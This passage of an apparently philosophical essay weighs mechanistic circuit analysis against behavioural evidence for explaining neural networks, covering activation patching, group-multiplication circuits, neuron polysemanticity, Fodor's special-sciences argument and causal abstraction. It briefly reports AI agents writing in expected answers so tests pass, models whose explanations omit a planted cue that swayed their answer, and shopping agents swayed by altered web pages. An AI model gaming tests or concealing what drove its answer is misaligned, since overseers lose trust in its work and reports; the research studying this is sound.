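Makelov and colleagues showed that this also happens in language models, on the indirect-object task and when models recall facts. Search methods are prone to it because they look for any direction that has the desired effect, and the diagonal does. Checking outputs alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. A researcher would have to check whether the patch produces activity that occurs on ordinary inputs, or whether A and B each have the expected effect when patched separately.

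Méloux and colleagues discuss a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and others (2024), who defended the search method partly by arguing that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. That may be enough for steering, but it doesn't show how the model produces its ordinary answers, which is where mechanistic evidence is supposed to have an advantage.

### Three explanations of group multiplication

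Successive circuit studies can disagree even when researchers study the same task and have full access to small networks. In one such dispute, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one and then the other. Mathematicians call a set of rearrangements like this a group, and call combining its members multiplication.

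Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. To combine a and b, it gives every possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The network they analysed most closely used two sets of matrices. For the larger set, the score equals the number of objects left in their original places after combining a, b and the reversal of c, minus one. Only the correct answer puts all five objects back, so it gets the highest score, 4. The smaller set records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

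The formula predicts something about the network's outputs, so Chughtai and colleagues first tested it on those alone. The two patterns of scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's own scores, and keeping only those patterns reduced the network's error by 70%. The researchers then found the matrices in the network's weights and activations, and showed that removing them destroyed its performance.

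Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but argued that it works out which cosets the answer belongs to rather than multiplying matrices. A coset is a batch of related rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. Both teams supported their accounts with interventions and close study of the weights.

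Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had overlooked. The network learns a small set of points, and each matrix shuffles those points among themselves. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. This helps to reconcile the two accounts, since the matrices do the shuffling and all the rearrangements that send a given point to the same place form a coset.

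Wu and colleagues supported their account by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network. The program calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest in the idealised version, and the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for that difference to reverse, the real network must give the correct answer. The program adds up these cases to get a minimum accuracy, which remains valid even if a bad explanation makes it lower.

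The program could compute the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so an explanation is useful only if it saves work. For networks trained on five objects, the new explanation gave a guarantee three times faster than checking every pair, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Wu and colleagues couldn't get an informative guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

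This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, though it doesn't show that everything in the earlier accounts was wrong. Wu and colleagues may have failed to build a proof from the earlier explanations partly because of how they tried to do it, and their own explanation gave no such strong guarantee for more than half the networks. Having a circuit wasn't enough to settle the dispute, because both sides already had one. New internal structure, combined with a stricter test of how well each account predicted the network's correct answers, settled it as far as anything did.

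### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, a dispute began over how easily researchers can label a circuit's parts. Many researchers study stand-ins for neurons, such as sparse autoencoder features, because neurons seemed polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they have too few neurons to give each concept its own. If neurons were readable after all, researchers could avoid some of the errors that stand-ins introduce.

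Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped establish the older view, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026). One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects V shapes. He argues that most apparent mixtures are generalisations of this kind, or related offshoots that a neuron acquires during training.

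His preliminary audit covered Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that these figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single thing.

The press compared these numbers with a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. That project studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, with weaker tools and a different standard, so the newsletter thezvi was right to reject a direct comparison. A closer comparison appears in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL itself have one main meaning. Even this comparison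 doesn't separate the effect of better tools from the effect of a new way of deciding what a neuron means.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times reports that he also worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it.

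Cammarata and others at Goodfire published a companion paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claims much better than the essay had, using a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers used AI agents to write a description of each neuron, and with these descriptions another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

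These results answer part of Nanda's objection, because a description that is too loose should predict badly. But telling a matching passage from random text is fairly easy, and a small average rise in error could hide a large effect on rare inputs. Tigges and colleagues say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The Qwen3-32B percentages remain preliminary estimates because the paper's main results come from another model. Cammarata had said it would cover models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, in more detail, but its headline results don't include them.

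Later that month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provided some independent support. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it made the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

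A circuit analysis doesn't fully settle whether a neuron has "one job", because the neuron could contribute one concept now and an unrelated one later. The answer also depends partly on whether we describe the neuron's inputs or its outputs, and on how broad a job can be. Better experiments can show how well a description predicts the neuron's activity and effects, but they can't by themselves determine how strictly to define "one job".

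### Stricter tests for mechanistic claims

Mechanistic researchers can reply that these errors are a reason to improve standards, not to give mechanistic evidence less weight. Behavioural researchers kept running experiments after badly designed ones had misled people. Eftekharizadeh (2026) developed one such standard in *What Would Falsify It?* for claims about whether a model's explanation of an answer uses the same information that produced the answer.

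His experiment begins with a behavioural test. He gave language models multiple-choice questions, adding a sentence which claimed that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. To measure the effect of this cue, he calculated

P(answer = X | cue) − P(answer = X | no cue),

where X is the wrong option. The second term matters because a model would sometimes choose that option anyway. Over 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, from about 22%. When he asked for an explanation, those models rarely mentioned the expert.

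We can't tell from the outputs whether the cue influenced the explanation without being mentioned, or whether the model generated a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the model's internals. He considered three kinds of evidence that researchers often offer in such cases, and paired each with a control designed to remove the cue while changing as little else as possible.

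| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for producing any text | Use other components of similar type and general importance |
| Copying activity from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activity would change it | Copy activity from a run with another cue or a neutral sentence |
| A direction in the activity predicts the cue | The model encodes the cue but doesn't use it | Fit a direction by the same method to scrambled cue labels |

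An intervention should be judged by its effect minus the effect of a control. In the most impressive case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the cue very accurately, and altering the model's activity along it had a much larger effect than altering it along a random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had supposedly chosen.

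None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activity by different amounts, which makes the result hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that causal use of the cue is "not established". A model might still use the cue through a path he didn't test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a broader standard in *Evaluating Explanations*. They draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science to list properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. A good explanation should fit existing observations, be simple, predict new observations, and be hard to adjust afterwards to fit any result. They think current circuit methods do well on accuracy and on making testable claims, but poorly on predicting new observations and on unifying different tasks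 under common principles.

They favour proofs like those of Wu and colleagues because such proofs reward explanations that are both accurate and simple. Jaburi worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

The reply is largely right. An analysis that has survived good controls deserves more confidence than one that hasn't, and the errors above don't justify treating both alike. But the reply justifies more confidence only in particular results, not in mechanistic evidence in general. Under stricter standards, researchers will also more often have to say that they haven't established anything. An analysis that establishes nothing is no reason to reject a well-supported behavioural account, or to accept one that the outputs didn't already support.

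### Which disputes a circuit can settle

A sound circuit analysis can settle whether a component contributes to a particular behaviour on the inputs tested. It can also show which of two proposed algorithms a model uses if they would produce different internal activity or respond differently to an intervention, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do. It can therefore overturn a model's account of its own reasoning, or a researcher's guess based on the model's correct answers. In small networks with complete access, it can support a guarantee about performance on every possible input.

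It is much harder to show that a network *doesn't* do something than to show that it does. Removing one path may leave a backup in place, and failing to find a path doesn't show that there isn't one. Finding a circuit on one set of sentences also doesn't show what the network does on others, or whether it uses the same circuit there.

If two explanations predict the same outputs and the same results for every intervention researchers can perform, researchers can't use circuit analysis to choose between them without another standard, such as simplicity. Circuit analysis also can't settle questions of definition, such as how broad a neuron's role can be and still count as "one job", or how much two algorithms, such as the Clock and the Pizza, must differ to count as distinct. If the dispute is over what a model answered, or how often, researchers should just check its outputs.

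## Does the special-sciences argument free higher-level explanations from deferring to mechanism?

Better tools could remove many of the limits of circuit analysis. Some philosophers offer a more lasting reason not to defer to mechanism. They argue that sciences such as psychology and economics describe real patterns, and that no lower-level science can replace these descriptions, however good its instruments. If neural networks have such patterns, researchers might be entitled to trust a well-supported higher-level account of a model even when a circuit-level account seems to contradict it.

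### Fodor's argument against reduction

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued against the view that every science must eventually reduce to physics. The special sciences are all the sciences other than physics, from palaeontology to economics.

Ruth Millikan gives a simple case of reduction in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists can derive this rule by identifying baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. This is reduction in the precise sense meant here, because each term in the cooks' rule matches a single chemical kind and the laws of chemistry connect those kinds.

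Fodor thinks that most special sciences don't match up with physics so neatly. His main example is Gresham's law in economics, which says roughly that bad money drives good money out of circulation. His argument has five steps:

1. To reduce a law of the form "S₁ brings about S₂", scientists need a physical law of the form "P₁ brings about P₂". They also need two bridge laws, one matching S₁ to the physical kind P₁ and the other matching S₂ to P₂.
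2. Many higher-level kinds are multiply realised. People can pay with strings of shell beads, banknotes or signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically.
3. The physical counterpart of "monetary exchange" is therefore a very long disjunction, which lists one physical description after another with "or" between them.
4. Disjunctions like this don't figure in laws. Sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and friction produces heat, but it isn't a law that sunlight-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat.
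5. There is therefore no bridge law for monetary exchange, and Gresham's law doesn't reduce to physics, even though every payment is a physical event.

Fodor uses "token physicalism" for the claim that every event a science describes is physical. He suspects that many scientists believe in reduction only because they confuse it with this weaker claim. He treats the failure of reduction as an empirical matter. Each higher-level kind could turn out to match one physical kind, but he thinks this is very unlikely. For example, nervous systems may reach the same psychological result by quite different neural means, and a computer might share our psychology without having neurons.

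Multiple realisation should be common wherever a process selects for effects. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, attributes it in living things to natural selection, which favours variants for what they do, regardless of how they are built. Training is similar, because it normally adjusts a network's weights according to its outputs. The Clock and Pizza networks are a small example, since they do the same sums in different ways.

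Fodor still gives lower-level science a role. He thinks the main point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms that make events follow higher-level laws, and these mechanisms also explain why the laws have exceptions. A theory of decision-making may correctly describe what people with certain beliefs and desires tend to do, even if a physiological lapse stops a particular person from doing it. Psychologists could remove the exceptions by defining a separate kind for every physical variation, but they would then have no general laws left.

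### The peg and the hole

Hilary Putnam gave a simpler argument in 1975. A board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam said the sizes and shapes explain this. A description of every atom in the peg and the board would bury the explanation in irrelevant detail, and it wouldn't apply to a peg made of anything else.

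Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. The peg's atoms affect whether it fits, unlike its colour. Sober thinks the choice between a general explanation and a detailed one depends on what we want to know. Doctors can explain a case of lung cancer by saying that the patient smoked, but they may also want to know which ingredient of the smoke caused it. That detail is relevant if different ingredients cause tumours that respond to different treatments.

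Sober is also unconvinced by Fodor's rule against disjunctive laws. At normal atmospheric pressure, water boils whenever its temperature is above 100°C. This would still be a law if we wrote it as a disjunction, saying that water boils at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. Fodor's defenders can reply that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while payments in beads and in banknotes work quite differently. Sober accepts the difference but doesn't see why it stops a disjunction from being a law. If someone could list every realisation of a higher-level kind and derive the higher-level law from the list, he thinks the derivation would be no less of an explanation for containing "or".

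Sober also draws a distinction that bears directly on neural networks, between deciding which theories to accept and deciding which accepted theory to cite in an explanation. Putnam and Fodor were concerned with explanation. They took the higher-level and lower-level accounts to be both true, and asked whether the lower-level account could explain what the higher-level one does. Their arguments therefore don't cover cases in which the two accounts conflict. For example, Putnam's argument about the peg doesn't settle which to believe if a measurement of the peg and a description of its atoms imply different widths.

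### Jade, pain and redundant causes

Jaegwon Kim accepted in 1992 that disjunctions of very different things don't figure in laws, and used this to argue against Fodor. Jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the jade a geologist has tested was jadeite, she has little evidence about nephrite, so her results don't support a general law about jade. Kim argued that the same is true of pain. If pain amounts to one physical state in humans and a completely different one in Martians, evidence about human pain doesn't carry over to Martian pain. Psychology would then break up into several local sciences, each of which might reduce to the physics of the creatures it studies. Millikan raises a similar objection, that multiply realised kinds would give us separate psychologies for humans, apes, Martians and robots.

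Fodor (1997) replied in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*. Being jade just means being one of the two minerals, but he thinks pain is a state defined by what it does. Such a state, he thinks, can have laws of its own even if the list of its physical realisations has none. He argues that philosophers can't rule those laws out in advance, since "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". Barry Loewer complains in *Why is there Anything Except Physics* that Fodor wavers between a claim about what we can know and a claim about how the world is, and finds the second "immensely implausible".

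Researchers can learn from Kim without resolving this. A regularity found in one language model may not hold in another that works differently inside, just as results from jadeite may not apply to nephrite. Researchers can test both models, and if the regularity holds in many differently built models, that is evidence for a general law.

Kim's other objection is about causes. Suppose a pain makes someone wince. The pain depends on the state of her brain, and that brain state is enough to cause the wince. Unless the wince has two complete causes, the pain seems to contribute nothing to causing it. A similar worry applies to networks, since the activations are enough to produce the output without a "strategy" or a "belief" as a further cause.

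Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, argues that a higher-level explanation is redundant only if a lower-level one can replace it without loss. This changes the test for redundancy without claiming that higher-level states add any causal power. Many explanations in the special sciences concern a distribution of outcomes, such as how often people make mistakes under mental strain. To replace one of these, a lower-level account must have support independent of the results it is meant to explain, and it must reproduce how those results change across conditions in as much detail as the question requires.

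Zhang illustrates this with an imaginary experiment in which people choose between two answers. Psychologists want to explain why slow errors become more common when a second task increases the mental load. In one neural model, a signal gets through with probability 0.8 under low load and produces a fast, correct answer. When it doesn't get through, the person makes a slow guess and is right half the time. In another neural model, all errors are fast, and answering slowly gives people time to correct themselves. For easy questions under low load, the two models imply these probabilities:

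| Outcome | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and correct | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fast and wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Slow and correct | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Slow and wrong | 0.1 | 0 |

Both models give an error rate of 0.1 and a fast-answer rate of 0.8. They still agree on both rates under high load, but only the first model explains the slow errors, which never happen in the second. When the load increases, the first model's signal gets through with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, so slow errors rise from 0.1 to 0.2. On harder questions they rise from 0.2 to 0.3. If independent evidence supports the first model's probabilities, that model can replace the psychological explanation of the increase without loss, whereas the second model might explain only the overall error rate.

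Under Zhang's test, whether a higher-level explanation is autonomous depends on the case. The test also applies naturally to circuits, which can match a network's average performance while getting individual answers wrong. It probably won't satisfy anyone who thinks only causes can explain, because Zhang allows that all the causation may happen at the lower level. But that dispute has little bearing on which explanation to believe first, since researchers can be wrong about what a network's activations do.

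### Two kinds of autonomy

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, distinguish two claims that people often conflate. Ontological autonomy is the claim that higher-level kinds can't be identified with lower-level kinds. Methodological autonomy is the claim that scientists can and should study the higher level without evidence from the lower one. They argue that multiple realisation supports the first claim but not the second.

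Their example is chess. People can play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts on a beach, or on a computer, so being a pawn can't be the same thing as having a certain shape. Someone who already knows the rules can study pawn strategy without caring what the pieces are made of. But suppose an observer has to work out the rules by watching a game. She notices that all the pieces in the front row are the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they move in the same way. She wouldn't have that clue if the players were using coconuts, but that doesn't make it less useful when they are using an ordinary set.

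Researchers who study a trained network are usually in the observer's position, because nobody specified or recorded its rules. Evidence about its parts can help them work out what it is doing, even if another network could do the same thing with different parts.

McGrath and Russin find the same mistake on opposite sides of an older debate. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already described, so psychologists could ignore the details. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale drew the opposite conclusion in 1999. They showed that brain research had repeatedly shaped psychological theories of vision, and inferred that mental states are not multiply realised. Both arguments depend on the mistaken assumption that neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology if mental states were multiply realised.

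Bechtel and Mundale also argued that philosophers describe brain states too finely. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by their function, and recognise the same area in different species despite physical differences. Animals of different species might therefore share a brain state when they are in pain. McGrath and Russin answer that this argument doesn't extend to artificial networks. To include them, we would have to define the prefrontal cortex, for example, purely by what it does, and it would then be multiply realised itself. This seems right, but Bechtel and Mundale have a point that whether two systems do something "in different ways" depends on how much detail we include, as the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza showed.

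Fodor comes closest to methodological autonomy when he discusses how scientists confirm generalisations. He says that whether the events covered by a generalisation have anything in common physically is often "entirely irrelevant" to how well confirmed it is. So if two networks add numbers by different methods, the difference is no evidence against the claim that both of them add. Facts about a network's internal workings can still be evidence, though. If researchers find that a network has no step for carrying a digit, that counts against the claim that it adds by carrying, whatever other networks do.

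The chess example also shows that evidence can be relevant without having priority. Suppose the players have lost a pawn and put a spare knight in its place. Its shape suggests that it moves differently from the other pieces in the row. After watching it move like a pawn for several turns, the observer should conclude that it is a pawn. McGrath and Russin show that lower-level evidence can bear on a higher-level theory. They don't claim that it should override the theory whenever the two conflict, and they leave open whether another argument could justify studying the mind from the top down.

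### Starting from the top with neural networks

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give such an argument for neural networks in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think AI researchers should look for higher-level regularities, as scientists do when they study other systems with huge numbers of interacting parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain what someone does by adding up the contributions of their neurons.

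They doubt that a short mechanistic explanation of a large model is possible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. A summary that short would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model made by DeepMind. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

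Hendrycks and Hiscott rely mostly on the difficulty of studying the parts, whereas Fodor thought this difficulty wasn't the main reason we do psychology. In his view, we would still need psychology if we could see every neuron, because psychological kinds wouldn't match any neural kinds. The difficulty is a good reason to be careful about where to spend money and effort now, but it would become a weaker one if the tools improved. Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases also applies to short higher-level descriptions, which leave things out too.

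Representation engineering, the method Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, also studies the inside of the network rather than its behaviour, but in larger units. Researchers look for patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and strengthen or weaken them to make a model more honest, for example. Hendrycks and Hiscott support this choice by noting that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. But researchers learned this by removing parts of the network, and couldn't have learned it from the outputs of an intact model.

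Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist. In biology, mechanisms are nested inside one another. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in an explanation of how a circuit works, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's surface. Both levels are mechanistic, and looking for mechanisms doesn't require treating the smaller parts as more important or more real. The same is true of a neural network's neurons, features and larger stages of processing.

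This is a good answer to the charge of reductionism, though it doesn't make large models easier to study. It also implies that "mechanistic" doesn't mean "lower-level". Fodor's argument gives no reason to prefer behavioural evidence over a mechanistic account at a suitably high level.

The positive case for behavioural research rests on what it can discover. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer and colleagues argued that carefully analysing a task and the behaviour it produces is the best way to find out what processes are involved. They thought neuroscientists should usually do this before asking how the brain carries out those processes. Interventions on neurons can then test causal claims.

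Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about AI agents, which act over many steps in settings such as websites. They start from equifinality, which means reaching the same result by different routes. Suppose two agents each edit a program to fix a bug, and both programs then pass every test. One agent has written in the right answers for the tested cases, while the other has repaired the underlying fault. This difference is visible in their edits to the code but not in their test scores.

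They put this more formally. Let M be the score, φ the property we care about, such as the agent's strategy, and A and B two agents. The score fails to identify the property if

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B).

A good behavioural test adds a measure of the agents' actions that differs whenever φ differs. For example, researchers restricted a robot controller to full-strength commands in either direction, and it scored as well as ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks. Such commands can damage a physical robot. The score didn't reveal this problem, but the sequence of commands would. However, no behavioural measure can separate two agents that act alike in every condition researchers try.

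Behavioural tests can also reveal causes if researchers change one thing at a time. In earlier work, Cherep and colleagues built software that intercepts web pages and alters details such as a product's price or rating before a shopping agent sees them. The agents responded far more strongly than people did to every kind of cue the team varied. The team established this without finding a circuit, and the result would be hard to predict from a circuit found in one agent. They regard mechanistic work as complementary. They think it can support strong causal claims within one system, but that its findings are hard to turn into descriptions that hold across settings.

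### Inner states and single models

Even if Fodor's argument against reduction is sound, it gives purely behavioural accounts less protection than it might seem to, because the psychology he defends is about inner states. In the main text of *Special Sciences* he supposes, for illustration, that psychologists classify states by the behaviour they cause, but he adds in a note that there is no chance of this being true. He thinks it more likely that they could classify states by those of an abstract machine that models the whole organism. A theory of that machine's internal steps can be wrong even if it predicts every output correctly.

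In a neural network, the counterpart of Fodor's psychology is an account of the algorithm, such as the higher-level claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1. Carrying is multiply realised, since children, cash registers and computer programs can all do it. But evidence about Haiku's circuits can still count against the claim, because the claim is true only if those circuits realise carrying in some way.

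Behavioural generalisations can still be autonomous in the ontological sense. Gresham's law isn't about inner states, and the pattern that Cherep and colleagues found in shopping agents may hold for agents that differ greatly inside. In such cases, there may be no single circuit that could replace the generalisation. Fodor's argument can support keeping the generalisation as a description of how agents behave, but it doesn't support inferring a particular inner strategy from that behaviour.

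Another difficulty is that Fodor was mainly defending generalisations that cover many different systems, whereas disputes about neural networks often concern one model. Kim's local sciences are relevant to these disputes, because even if no physical kind matches pain in every creature, one might match it in humans. Similarly, there may be no circuit for addition in general, but a particular model adds by a particular mechanism, which researchers can try to find.

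A single system can also realise the same function in different ways. Fodor allows that different neural structures might do the same psychological job at different times, as well as in different organisms. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a modest example. When they take over from the name movers, "the model picks the right name" is still true, though different components are responsible. So an account of one set of components doesn't fully replace the higher-level description, even within a single network.

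A general law can nevertheless be a poor guide to one model. Sober shows why with a formula. Suppose a higher-level property P has two possible realisations, A₁ and A₂. The probability that something with P will also have Q is then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P).

This is an average over the two realisations, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose half of the models that pass a benchmark use a sound method and solve 95% of unfamiliar problems, while the other half use a shortcut and solve 45%. The average for the whole group is 70%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points for every model in it.

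A researcher who could tell which method a model uses would make a much better prediction. Suppose she identifies the method correctly 80% of the time, whichever it is. If she finds that a model uses the sound one, she should expect it to solve 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85% of unfamiliar problems. This agrees with Fodor, who expects lower-level science to explain exceptions. But she could also ignore the model's circuits and test it on a set of unfamiliar problems. If the set is large and representative, the result could be more accurate than her 85% estimate, and she should revise the estimate if the two disagree.

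The special-sciences argument only partly frees higher-level explanations from deferring to mechanism. A researcher can't reject a higher-level account merely because it has no neat counterpart among a network's circuits, since true accounts may have none. But if an account attributes certain internal steps to a particular model, something in that model has to carry them out. Evidence about the model's circuits can therefore count against the account, even if other systems could do the same thing differently.

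## When is a higher-level account true of a particular network?

A network's activity is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers need a rule for deciding when those numbers amount to the steps of an algorithm, such as carrying the 1. In the theory of causal abstraction, the rule is that an algorithm is true of a network if it correctly summarises what the network does, including what it does when someone interferes with its internal activity.

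### Two models and a map

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory for neural networks, building on definitions that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019. The theory uses a map to relate a detailed model to a simpler one.

The detailed model, L, is the network. Its variables are the inputs, the internal units and the outputs, and a rule calculates the value of each unit and output from earlier ones. The simpler model, H, is the proposed algorithm, written in the same form but with only a few variables. The map, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. In the basic version, it gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units and a way of reading a value from them, such as counting activity above 0.5 as 1, and leaves out any remaining units.

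Interventions need matching too. Write ω(i) for the change to the algorithm that corresponds to a change i in the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every i that has such a counterpart,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

A higher-level account is true of a network only if two procedures give the same outcome. In the first, we intervene on the network, let it run and summarise the result. In the second, we summarise the intervention and then carry it out on the higher-level algorithm.

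Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain unit represents the carried digit in schoolbook addition. While the network adds 12 and 34, which needs no carrying, she sets the unit's activity to 0.9. In the algorithm, this corresponds to carrying a 1 into the tens column, which gives 56 instead of 46. If the network still answers 46, the algorithm isn't true of it under this map, however many sums the network gets right.

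Researchers seldom know in advance which activity values are realistic, so they often use an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on a "source" input and record the value. Then they run it on a "base" input, replace the network's own value with the recorded one, and complete the run.

### Two networks that no input can tell apart

Two small networks each take three bits, a, b and c, and output a XOR b XOR c, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. One first computes S = a XOR b, stores it in an internal unit, and then combines it with c. The other first computes T = b XOR c, stores it in an internal unit, and then combines it with a. They give the same output on all eight inputs, so no input-output test can distinguish them.

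A single interchange intervention can do this by copying the stored value from a run on the source input, (1, 1, 0), into a run on the base input, (1, 0, 1).

| | Network storing S | Network storing T |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the base | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the source | 0 | 0 |
| Stored value on the base | 1 | 1 |
| Stored value on the source | 0 | 1 |
| Output on the base after copying | 0 XOR 1 = 1 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |

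If the network stores S, the output changes from 0 to 1. If it stores T, the copied value is the same as the one it replaces, and the output stays at 0. But the researcher has to know which unit to copy, and the test only distinguishes between the two algorithms she has thought of.

One swap could succeed by luck, so researchers usually try many and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Here there are 64 ways to choose a base and a source, and the S algorithm gives the same output as the network that stores S for all 64.

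If the source's bits are a′, b′ and c′, the S algorithm implies that the output after the swap should be a′ XOR b′ XOR c. The network that stores T instead gives a XOR b′ XOR c′. The two agree only when a and c both differ between the base and the source, or both stay the same. That happens in 32 of the 64 cases, so the wrong algorithm scores 50%. But it would score 100% if the researcher happened to choose only pairs that differ in nothing but b, so the choice of swaps matters as much here as the choice of inputs does in a behavioural test.

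Trained networks rarely store a value in a single unit. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They built one network by hand to follow this algorithm, and confirmed that the network and the algorithm agreed on every swap. The weights of a network that had learned the task from examples gave no clue to how it worked. The algorithm fit this network only after researchers had rotated the axes used to describe a layer's activity, so that each new axis combined many units. They found the rotation by training it to make swaps succeed.

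### Accounts with no internal variables

A purely behavioural account is the limiting case of this scheme. Its simpler model has only two variables, the input and the output, so a researcher can intervene only on the input, and the matching condition requires only that the network and the account give the same output for every input. Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy likewise becomes ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. The S and T algorithms would then both score 100% on both networks.

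Several accounts can therefore be true of one network. The network that stores S outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. It also computes a XOR b and then combines the result with c. A complete list of its weights would be a third true account. Each of the first two accounts summarises the next by leaving something out. Williams and colleagues cite causal abstraction to support their view that descriptions at different levels can serve different purposes.

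Two correct summaries of the same network can't contradict each other, so if a behavioural account and a mechanistic account conflict, at least one is incorrect. We can't tell which from the definition, because either could fail to match the network. The definition also covers every input and every matched intervention, while researchers only ever try some of them. Causal abstraction defines what makes an account true, but it doesn't rank the evidence that an account is true.

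### When the simpler account is the better explanation

If several accounts are true, we may still want to know which to cite when explaining something. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Citing the target's being scarlet as the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a crimson one. "The target was coloured" is too broad, since the pigeon doesn't peck at blue. "The target was red" fits because the pigeon pecks at every shade of red and at no other colour. Yablo called a cause like this proportional to its effect, and Geiger and colleagues recommend the same test for deciding how finely to divide the values in a model.

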